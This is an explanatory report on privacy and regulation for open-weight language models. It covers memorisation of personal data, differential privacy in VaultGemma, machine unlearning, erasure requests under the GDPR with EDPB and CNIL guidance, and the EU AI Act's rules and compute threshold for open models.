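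Contact details also circulate in many slightly different layouts, so they may have the same weakness. They are also short. If a phone number takes up ten tokens, the chance that none of them falls in a gap is about 82 per cent (0.98^10). The method probably protects a chapter much better than it protects a phone number, but the planted passages don't test this.

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), which introduced the method, says it has a relatively small effect on performance but comes with no guarantee. Apertus 70B averaged 51.4 per cent on one set of tests, compared with 65.8 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The two models differ in many other ways, so this gap doesn't show how much the privacy measures lowered Apertus's score.

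### Differential privacy and VaultGemma

Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. It limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. Suppose D and D′ are two training sets that differ by one piece, M is the training process, and S is any set of possible results. Then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. To provide this protection, the developer caps how far each piece of training data can move the weights in any training step, then adds random noise.

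In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion weights, trained from the start with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, training on a given sequence can raise the probability of any result to at most about 7.4 times what it would otherwise be, plus δ. For example, suppose a ten-digit phone number appears in only one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of producing it. VaultGemma's chance would then be less than one in a billion.

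The noise made VaultGemma much less capable than an ordinary Google model of the same size. Its results are closer to those of GPT-2, which came out in 2019:

| Test (per cent correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

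Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole difference. But VaultGemma would still be a poor choice for summarising a medical letter. Private training also requires far more computing for a given model size, because the developer has to average the noise over very large batches. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences in each step.

The guarantee applies to each training sequence rather than each person. In Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. If a sequence appears k times, the limit on leakage grows from e^ε to e^(kε). Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, which would raise the limit from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. Actual leakage may be far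 lower, but a limit that high ensures little protection.

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million randomly chosen training passages and detected no memorisation. Diwan and colleagues tested it on about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile. It completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Both results can be right, since most randomly chosen passages are rarely repeated. Differential privacy therefore protects people very well if their details appear only once or twice in the training data, but much less if their details appear widely across the web.

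### Removing a person after training

Suppose someone finds that a published model repeats her phone number and asks the developer to remove it. The developer can't delete it like a row in a database, because what the model learned about her is spread across weights that also store everything else it learned.

The dependable method is to take her data out of the training set and train again from scratch, which is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Machine unlearning tries to get a similar result more cheaply. Some methods come with a proof that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. The cheaper, approximate ones adjust the finished model to suppress what it learned, and Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, explain why these are unreliable:

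- The developer first has to find out what the model holds about her, and current tests often miss things.
- Traces may remain, and there is no standard way to check. Nazare and colleagues cite research in which a fact deleted in English usually survived in Spanish or Chinese.
- Each removal can damage the model's other abilities, and the damage may grow quickly as requests accumulate.

Unlearning can expose the person who asked for it. Researchers have reconstructed deleted data by comparing models before and after a removal. With an open-weight model, anyone who kept the old weights can make that comparison.

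Even perfect unlearning would remove the data only from the developer's own copy and the copies of users who install the update. Meta's Llama models had passed a billion downloads by March 2025. People also fine-tune and combine published models, then share the results under new names, and these models may still contain the same phone number. Graßhoff and colleagues call them "models in the dark", because neither the woman nor the original developer can trace them all.

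Apertus's developers offer a partial solution. In their use policy, quoted in *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, they promise a regularly updated file based on people's deletion requests. The file contains hashes, short codes computed from the details to be removed, and users can apply it as a filter on the model's output. The developers strongly advise downloading it every six months. Filtering is cheaper than changing the weights and can also work on models derived from this one, but the personal details stay in the weights and users can ignore the file. Anyone who has the file can also test guesses against it. If it covers phone numbers, someone could use a computer to try every possible number and learn which numbers' owners had requested deletion, unless the developers designed the codes to prevent this.

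These limits make measures taken before release much more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. They are also why it matters whether the law treats the weights themselves as personal data.

### The privacy cost of publishing training data

Publishing the training data makes a model much easier to audit. Subramani and colleagues could tell a memorised address from an invented one by searching the published training data, the Pile. Diwan and colleagues sent VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names, and two replies matched real people. Because Google hasn't published VaultGemma's training data, they couldn't tell whether the model had memorised those details or produced them by chance. Public data also lets ordinary people check whether their details are included and ask for removal before the next model is trained.

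Publishing the training data exposes a person far more than publishing the model does. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile, a published training dataset, contains 12.6 million email addresses. Their largest model repeated about a fifth of the addresses they tested, and only when they supplied the text that came before each one. Anyone who downloads the Pile can collect nearly all the addresses in it with a simple search program. Most of this text was already on the web, but copies of a published dataset remain even after a website's owner takes down the original page.

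The researchers faced this conflict in their own work. They refused to hire outside help to check the addresses because that would have shown people's details to more strangers. As a result, they could check only 1,750 of the strings their detectors had found. They published the detectors, hoping to help developers clean their data more than they helped anyone collect personal details.

Apertus's developers published the scripts that rebuild their dataset, including the steps that mask personal details. Outsiders can therefore examine every decision, although the scripts start from web collections that other groups have already made public. The developers also published the book passages they had planted, so outsiders can measure how readily the models memorise text without seeing anyone's address. This is probably the best compromise for studying a model's general behaviour, but it doesn't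 help the woman with the phone number, who needs to know what the model learned about her. Finding that out requires searching the real data, and a developer that wants to keep the data private would have to let trusted auditors search it.

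## How the GDPR applies to published models

European regulators think the GDPR can apply to a model's weights as well as to its training data. Where it does, whoever publishes the weights needs a legal basis for doing so, and people whose personal data the weights contain can ask for erasure, even after others have copied the model.

### When a model is anonymous

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The national authorities had no common position on this question. The EDPB replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). National authorities are supposed to follow the opinion closely, but the courts ultimately decide what the GDPR means.

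The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so developers would like their models to count as anonymous. The EDPB refused to assume that they all do. Weights contain no readable records, but information can still relate to a person if software can get it out. Some models fail at once, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For the others, an authority has to be satisfied that two things are very unlikely:

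- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the weights;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

Under paragraphs 38 to 43, the authority judges this by first applying the usual test for anonymised datasets, which is whether anyone could single out a person, link records about them or infer something about them. The EDPB thinks most models will then need a thorough evaluation, in which the authority considers every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, given the training data, the form of release, the cost and time involved, the available technology and whatever else an attacker might know. It must also consider people who were never supposed to have access.

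The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person whose data the developer used, so a low average is not enough. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B repeated hundreds of phone numbers in the test by Nazare and colleagues, so it would seem to fall well short of this standard.

But Meta could reasonably reply that the testers supplied the text that came before each number, and someone who has that text usually has the web page with the number on it. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, a name alone was almost never enough. The answer may depend on whether the original page is still online. If its owner has deleted it but a copy of the opening lines survives, the model reveals a number the attacker couldn't easily find elsewhere.

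### Why a public model may fail where an internal one passes

In paragraph 46, the EDPB says an authority might reach different conclusions about a model that only employees can use and one open to the public. An unknown number of people can attack a public model, using methods nobody can list in advance.

Suppose a model produces a certain person's address once in every 10,000 attempts. An employee who tries 20 prompts has a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing it. Someone with the weights can run 50,000 prompts without anyone noticing and has a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999^50,000), though they would still have to recognise the right address among the wrong ones. The same weights could therefore count as anonymous while a company keeps them in-house, but as personal data once they are published on Hugging Face.

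The EDPB also tells authorities to consider direct access to the model, and notes that output controls may not protect against such access. A filter on a company's chatbot can therefore support a claim of anonymity for a closed model but not for an open one. Developers of open models have to rely on measures that affect the weights themselves, such as cleaning the training data or differential privacy, which the EDPB singles out as crucial. This gives VaultGemma a much better claim to anonymity than most open models, at least for people whose details rarely appear in its training data.

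Testing helps a developer show that a model is anonymous, but a model that resists known attacks may not resist new ones. A finding that an open model is anonymous could therefore become wrong years after release, when it is too late for the developer to fix the model. The developer also has to document its tests and the measures it took to make the model anonymous. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that those measures were effective, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule.

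### Hamburg's view and the *EDPS v SRB* judgment

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken a different view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that large language models store no personal data. According to the paper, the weights record relationships between tokens, and none of these numbers is about a particular person. The paper also argued that extracting training data generally takes too much effort to count as a method people are reasonably likely to use.

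On this view, merely keeping a copy of a model is not processing personal data. The GDPR still covers the training, the prompts and the answers. A person can ask a company to stop its chatbot from giving out her phone number, but she has no rights over the model itself. A company can also lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. This would make open release easier, because publishing, hosting and downloading weights would all fall outside the GDPR.

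The argument about tokens is weak. A compressed file of phone numbers also consists of numbers that mean nothing individually, but nobody would call it anonymous. The argument is also hard to reconcile with what Cooper and colleagues found, which is that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of a Harry Potter novel. The argument about effort is better, since the EDPB's test depends on which methods are reasonably likely to be used. But the effort required varies from model to model, so this argument supports the EDPB's case-by-case approach rather than Hamburg's general rule.

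In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related question in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key. The Court held that such data are personal data only for holders who have reasonable means of identifying the people. The agency could identify them, so it had to judge from its own position, at the time it collected the comments, whether it had a duty to tell them who would receive their data.

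A company that runs an open model inside a locked-down tool, and has no realistic way to extract anyone's details, could now use the judgment to argue that the weights are not personal data for that company. The judgment helps a publisher much less. The Court added that people remain identifiable in a transfer if the sender can't rule out that recipients will have reasonable means of identifying them, and someone who publishes weights makes them available to everyone. The comparison is also imperfect because the comments had codes instead of names, while a model that produces a name and a phone number together has already identified the person.

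### The legitimate interest test

If the weights do contain personal data, or if the training data did, the developer needs a legal basis for using them. Consent is impractical for text scraped from the web, because no developer can ask hundreds of millions of strangers. Most developers rely instead on legitimate interest, which lets a controller (whoever decides why and how to use personal data) proceed without consent if it passes a three-step test:

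1. **A legitimate interest.** The purpose must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example.
2. **Necessity.** There must be no less intrusive way to achieve the purpose. If a model trained without personal data would do, the developer fails here. It also fails if it uses far more personal data than it needs.
3. **Balance.** The interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people concerned.

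Publishing a model openly complicates the first step. The EDPB expects a developer to explain what a model is for and whether it will go to third parties. A company that builds a fraud detector can explain this precisely, but one that publishes a general-purpose model can't know how others will use it.

The third step is usually the hardest. Authorities consider how sensitive and extensive the data are, what harm could follow, and what people could reasonably expect. Someone who complained about her landlord on a forum in 2009 probably didn't expect a developer to train a language model on her post. A sentence about AI in a privacy policy doesn't by itself create that expectation.

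A developer can improve the balance with measures that go beyond its legal duties. It can mask names and addresses, avoid websites that object to scraping, or offer everyone an unconditional opt-out. It can also wait between collecting the data and training on them, so that people have time to object. Apertus's Swiss developers took some of these steps, although Switzerland is outside the EU. An open developer can't rely on some of the EDPB's other suggestions, such as output filters, so it has to do more before release to reach the same balance.

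The GDPR bans the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions, so passing the test isn't enough to make using such data lawful. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the ban covers a whole dataset if the controller collected it in bulk, can't separate out the sensitive items, and has no exception for them. Web text is full of sensitive details, so applying the ruling strictly could make most large-scale training unlawful. The EDPB mentions the ruling but doesn't analyse its consequences.

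If a developer fails the test, an authority can fine it or order it to delete part of the training data. If deleting part of the data isn't possible, the authority can order the developer to delete the model, provided that this is proportionate. Deleting the model is a severe penalty for a closed developer, which loses its product. After an open release, deletion removes only the developer's copy, and people elsewhere can keep using the weights.

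### What a company must check before using someone else's model

A hospital that downloads an open model didn't choose the training data, but it can still be responsible for personal data in the weights. The EDPB covers this case in its "scenario 2", in which one company trained a model unlawfully and another deploys it. The hospital has to assess whether the developer trained the model lawfully. It should find out where the data came from, whether any came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found against the developer. The greater the risk to people in the training data, the more thoroughly the hospital has to check.

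Most open-weight developers publish too little for the hospital to do this check well. It can search for court rulings, but it can't inspect training data that the developer keeps private. The check is much easier for a model with a fully documented dataset, like Apertus. This gives fully open models a legal advantage over open-weight ones, though it rarely comes up in the debate about licences.

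The hospital also needs its own legal basis. If it relies on legitimate interest, the developer's unlawful training counts against the hospital in the balancing test. The EDPB would count filters or access limits somewhat in the hospital's favor if the hospital cannot bypass them, but a hospital that holds the model's weights will rarely have such safeguards.

None of this applies if the developer has made the model truly anonymous. The hospital can then run the model even if the training was unlawful, though the GDPR still covers the patient records the hospital enters. Developers therefore have much to gain from proving anonymity, and the EDPB warns authorities not to accept their claims without checking them.

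### How CNIL weighs openness

France's data protection authority, CNIL, has written more about open release than the EDPB has. In *The legal basis of legitimate interests* (2024), it says authorities should take openness into account in the legitimate interest test because of its potential benefits, so a developer that adds safeguards can cite publication in its favour.

Some of the benefits CNIL sees in open models concern privacy. In *Open source practices in artificial intelligence*, it points out that outsiders can test an open model for memorised personal data and choose the model that protects people best. If the developer also publishes the training data, people can check whether their details were used lawfully, but CNIL doesn't always recommend publishing the data because of the risk to privacy.

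Besides removable filters and the extraction of training data, the same analysis lists the risk that requests for erasure may never reach the people who hold copies. CNIL suggests several precautions:

- a licence that rules out the most dangerous uses;
- documentation of the model and at least a detailed description of its training data;
- tests before release that prompt the model for facts about real people in the training data;
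- a procedure for receiving requests, and a licence clause that obliges users to act on them.

CNIL also suggests that developers could collect the contact details of everyone who downloads a model. It concedes that this is contrary to the spirit of open source, although Meta has done it with Llama. A licence that bans certain uses also fails to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. A developer may therefore have to make its model less open to get the most credit for openness under the GDPR.

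CNIL described these ideas as work in progress. In June 2025 it said it would prepare a new sheet on open-source release, after comments on its earlier draft. It also promised recommendations in the second half of that year on the responsibilities of everyone in the AI supply chain, including a study of open source. According to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*, CNIL's programme for 2026 still included clarifying how the GDPR applies to models that aren't anonymous. Companies that modify open models need that guidance most, since they are neither the original developers nor ordinary users.

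### An erasure request for a model with many derivatives

Suppose a woman in Lyon discovers that an open-weight model outputs her phone number when someone types the beginning of an old forum post. The model has thousands of derivatives, and she wants the number removed from the model and all its derivatives.

She first writes to the developer, which has one month to respond, or three if the request is complicated. The developer may say that it can't find her data in the weights, and CNIL accepts in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024) that this will usually be true. But it must then, if possible, let her send information that would help, such as the prompt that produces the number. A developer that agrees with Hamburg will answer that there is nothing in the weights to erase.

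If the developer still has the training data, it can delete her post and retrain the model. CNIL expects it to consider doing so unless the burden would be disproportionate. That depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and how much harm a leak could do. The developer can also combine many people's requests and retrain periodically. It will almost certainly call the burden disproportionate if it must retrain a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to remove one phone number. It may filter the number from its own chatbot and leave the post out of its next model, but the published weights will not change.

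Even if the developer retrains the model, it has to get the new version to everyone who has the old one. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell each recipient about an erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. After an open release, the developer usually doesn't know who the recipients are. CNIL's suggested licence clause would oblige recipients to update. The MIT licence has no such clause, and a developer can't enforce one against people it is unable to find.

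The woman could then ask Hugging Face to remove the old weights from its site. This would stop many new downloads but wouldn't affect copies on other sites or people's own disks. How far the GDPR obliges Hugging Face to act is unclear. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* that an online marketplace was jointly responsible for personal data in a user's advertisement. That advertisement showed a woman's photographs and phone number, whereas nobody can tell what a file of weights contains by looking at it.

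The derivatives are harder still. CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d'IA en source ouverte* describes four common kinds:

| Kind of derivative | How someone makes it | What happens to the phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Trains the original further on new data | Probably remains, unless the new training happens to overwrite it |
| Quantised model | Rounds the weights to save memory | Probably remains |
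| Adapter | Usually trains a small set of extra weights to use with the original | Stays in the original, which users still have to load |
| Merged model | Combines the weights of several models | May remain, and could have come from any of them |

Correcting the original model doesn't fix these derivatives, except for adapters that users load with the new version. Each maker would have to start again from the new weights, and many have moved on to other projects. Companies that publish derivatives may have their own duties under the GDPR. CNIL asks whether hobbyists could rely on the exemption for purely personal activities, which would leave the woman without GDPR rights against them. Someone who only runs the model at home probably could, but someone who uploads a derivative publicly probably couldn't, because the Court of Justice has held since 2003 that publishing personal data on the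 open internet isn't a personal activity.

The woman can also complain to CNIL, which can order a company to erase data. Such an order is useful against a developer in Paris but much less so against one that has no office in Europe and denies that European law applies, as the companies behind DeepSeek did in Italy.

### What Genmod can find

CNIL first released Genmod, a tool that displays a family tree of the models on Hugging Face, in November 2025. A user can start from any model and see its ancestors and descendants. *Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025) explains that CNIL wants to trace personal data that models may pass on to their derivatives.

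CNIL released a faster version in August 2026, with an English interface and weekly updates. A search across all generations now takes about 20 seconds on average and sorts the results by downloads. The woman in Lyon could therefore find the most downloaded descendants of the model that repeats her number and write to their makers first.

Genmod doesn't test whether any of those models can output her number. She would have to try her prompt on each one, and fine-tuning may have changed which prompts work. The tool covers only what is public on Hugging Face, so it can't find private copies, models on other sites or the companies that use them. It will probably also miss derivatives whose makers didn't name the original. It can't notify anyone or delete anything. But it does make it harder for a developer to claim that finding the public derivatives of its model would take disproportionate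 effort.

### Meta's withholding of multimodal Llama models

Some developers have responded to the legal uncertainty by keeping models out of Europe. In May 2024, Meta told European users that it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts, relying on legitimate interest as its legal basis. Privacy groups complained, and Meta paused the plan in June at the Irish authority's request. In July, Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

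Meta's complaint was mainly about the GDPR rather than the AI Act. It said it had briefed regulators months earlier and received little feedback. It also said its products needed European data to reflect the region's languages and culture. It planned to release the models in Britain, which has a nearly identical data protection law but, in Meta's view, less uncertainty about how regulators would apply it.

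When Meta published Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with them, and the text-only models remained available. Llama 4 came with a similar restriction in April 2025.

Meta had grounds to cite legal uncertainty, since the Irish authority told the EDPB in September 2024 that national regulators had no harmonised position. But Meta was also campaigning for looser rules, and withholding a popular model was a good way to pressure regulators. The restriction did not protect the privacy of Europeans whose details might already be in the weights, because anyone outside the EU could download the model. It mostly affected European businesses that comply with licences.

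Some of the uncertainty has since eased. After the EDPB's opinion, Meta revised its plan to train on Europeans' public posts, giving users more notice and a simpler way to object. A German court refused to block the plan in May 2025, and Meta began training a few days later.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle several of these questions by amending the GDPR. Its proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would also change rules on cookies, data sharing and AI. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission presented it as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. The part that changes the AI Act became law in July 2026, but negotiations on the data protection part continue.

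Three of the proposed changes would matter to published models. The Commission wanted to write into the GDPR that information is not personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else could. A new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, subject to the balancing test and safeguards, including an unconditional right to object. The third would allow sensitive data that remain in a dataset or model despite a developer's efforts to keep them out.

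The change to the definition would have helped companies that use open models more than those that publish them, for much the same reasons that *EDPS v SRB* does. The safeguards in Article 88c would have been harder for open developers to meet, because they included protection against disclosure of personal data left in a model, which a closed developer can partly provide with a filter.

In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion strongly urging lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data. They said it went well beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept. They thought the clause on legitimate interest was unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 had already confirmed that developers could use that basis. They were more sympathetic to a narrow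 exception for leftover sensitive data, but wanted clearer limits and safeguards.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation. It also kept the clause on AI, now numbered Article 88bis, which would allow the use of personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many developers already rely on this basis, but whether they may do so is disputed, and the clause would explicitly permit it in the statute.

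The Austrian privacy group noyb (2026) calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". It argues that the clause would automatically put AI companies' commercial interests above people's rights, even when those people have never used the companies' products or wrote the chats or posts decades ago. The Council added references to the right to object and the duty to take suitable measures, but noyb points out that both already apply. It also expects the clause to help Google, Meta and Microsoft most, because they hold enormous stores of personal data that European companies lack.

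Noyb probably overstates how much would become lawful. Article 88bis refers to the GDPR's ordinary provision on legitimate interest, which includes the necessity and balancing tests, so a court could still find that a developer had failed them. Noyb's complaint about safeguards is stronger. If the Council's text adds nothing to existing duties, it has dropped the unconditional right to object that the Commission proposed. Under the ordinary rule, a person has to give reasons relating to her own situation, and the developer can refuse if it has compelling grounds. This matters most for open models, because an objection made before training is the only one likely to affect every copy.

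Developers want rules they can follow without years of litigation and often tell CNIL that the GDPR is hard to apply to training. Criteo (2024), a French advertising technology company, argued in a CNIL consultation that people's rights should apply to the personal data used in training but not to the model itself. It warned that limits on open source could harm competition and research, and asked regulators to help open-source contributors comply. It also wanted more exceptions for scientific research.

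Criteo's rule would be much easier to apply than the EDPB's, particularly for a small laboratory that can't afford to retrain. But it would leave the woman in Lyon with no claim over the weights of a model that repeats her phone number. CNIL rejects the idea that the GDPR prevents AI innovation in Europe (*AI system development*, 2026). Apertus is some evidence for CNIL's view, although it is not among the most capable models.

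The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported in October that its political camps were still far apart. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to decide in February 2027. It will then negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission. For now the existing GDPR applies, and developers who publish weights in Europe have to rely on Opinion 28/2024 and unfinished CNIL guidance.

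## How the EU AI Act treats open models

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that releases a general-purpose model openly has less paperwork than one that sells access to its model, unless the open model is among the most capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models qualify. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

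### What open developers don't have to do

Most of the duties fall on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion weights typically takes about that much computing. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose, however much computing its training took.

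| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
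| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

EU lawmakers reasoned that a developer that publishes a model's weights, along with information about its design and use, is already being transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data, so open developers still need to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data. The policy must include a way to find and respect copyright owners' objections to the use of their work.

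### Which licences qualify

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It can require users to credit the developer and to share their own versions on similar terms. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, add restrictions once a product has a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

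DeepSeek V4-Pro's MIT licence passes this test. Kimi K3's licence almost certainly fails it, because a hosting company above the revenue threshold has to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If it does fail, Moonshot must give regulators the same documents as a closed developer, even though anyone can download the model.

In some ways the Act is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative. A developer can qualify without publishing its training code or a detailed account of its data. Its licence can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the ban is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups.

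The developer also can't charge for the model. The Commission treats several indirect charges as payment, such as compulsory support contracts, or offering the model only on the developer's own website with advertisements. Optional paid services are allowed. DeepSeek can therefore sell API access to a model and keep the exemption, because anyone who doesn't want to pay can download the weights.

### The training-content summary and data protection

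The public summary is meant to help people, particularly copyright owners, enforce their rights. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 107*, it should describe the training data broadly, without technical detail, and take account of trade secrets. Developers fill in a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. PYMNTS reports that they must give the size of their datasets, name the public collections they used and list the top 10 per cent of the domain names they scraped, ranked by the amount of data.

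The summary could be a useful start for the woman in Lyon whose phone number a model repeats. If it lists her old forum, she has good reason to ask the developer about her post, but it won't help her if the forum is small and falls outside the top 10 per cent.

A list of every page would let her check immediately, but anyone trying to extract other people's details could also use it to choose which pages to use as prompts. The AI Act rewards developers for disclosing more, while data protection law requires them to control what they disclose about individuals. A list of domain names is a reasonable compromise because it identifies sources without reproducing their contents.

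That compromise could give the public more information without exposing anyone's details. The advocacy group Open Future proposed a weighted list of the top 5 per cent of domains, or 100,000 domains, for each type of data. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complains that the AI Office weakened this proposal and accepted broad ranges for the size of datasets. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that developers didn't know whether to apply the 10 per cent rule separately to text, images and video or to everything together.

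Developers have reasons to disclose as little as possible. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that a summary of their training data could expose them to lawsuits. The AI Office will check whether they have completed the form correctly, but not whether they used a particular work. The economic think tank Bruegel objects that copyright duties, including disclosure of where datasets came from, reduce the supply of training data and raise its price. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, however, praised an early version of the more detailed template, which one of its staff had helped to develop.

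Many leading developers have been slow to publish the required summaries of their training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found no summaries on the official template from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The blogger Maynard, writing after the release of Claude Fable 5, listed Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as missing summaries. Maynard attributes the gaps mainly to timing, because developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Timing can't explain the lack of a summary for Fable 5, which came out in 2026.

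The two laws also conflict over what a hospital needs to know before it uses an open model. Under the EDPB's opinion, the hospital should check whether the developer trained the model lawfully. But the AI Act excuses an open developer from giving documentation to the companies that build on its model, so the hospital may have only the public summary to check.

CNIL suggests that developers collect contact details from people who download their models, so that developers can pass on requests for erasure. But the European Commission treats compulsory collection of personal data like charging for the model, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing financially. A developer that follows CNIL's advice could therefore lose its exemption under the AI Act.

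### The line at 10^25 operations

The Act defines a model with systemic risk as one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Publishing the weights makes a model easier to inspect but no less dangerous, which is a good reason for the Act's exemption for open models to exclude those with systemic risk. The developer has to keep assessing the risks after release.

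Regulators can't easily measure a model's capability in advance, so the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the operations used to train several models, along with their scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

| Model | Weights | Training operations | Share of the threshold | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 210% | 126.0 |
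| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 660% | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 49% | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 42% | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 58% | 148.2 |

GPT-4 is above the Act's training-compute threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, although K2.5 is far more capable. Since 2023, developers have learned to train much more capable models with the same amount of compute.

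The newest open models are larger, and some have probably crossed the line. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens.

Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion weights for each token, so Epoch's estimate implies that Moonshot trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so training it on the same number of tokens would have taken about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the threshold. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion and would reach the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens, so it could be above or below it. Both calculations leave out later stages of training, which also count toward the threshold.

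Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes the threshold less reliable. A developer has to count the computing used to generate private training data, including those answers, but not the computing used to train the stronger model. It can therefore acquire abilities that took another developer 10^26 operations to produce and still report a figure below the threshold.

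A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the compute threshold, even if training hasn't finished. It can contest the systemic-risk classification by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced, and an open developer many months behind the frontier might succeed. Safeguards aren't grounds for an exemption, however safe they make the model.

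The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, benchmark results and number of business users. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would be a natural candidate because of its hacking ability, whatever its training compute. The extra duties start when the Commission informs the developer, which can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. For an open model, designation may come too late to affect the release.

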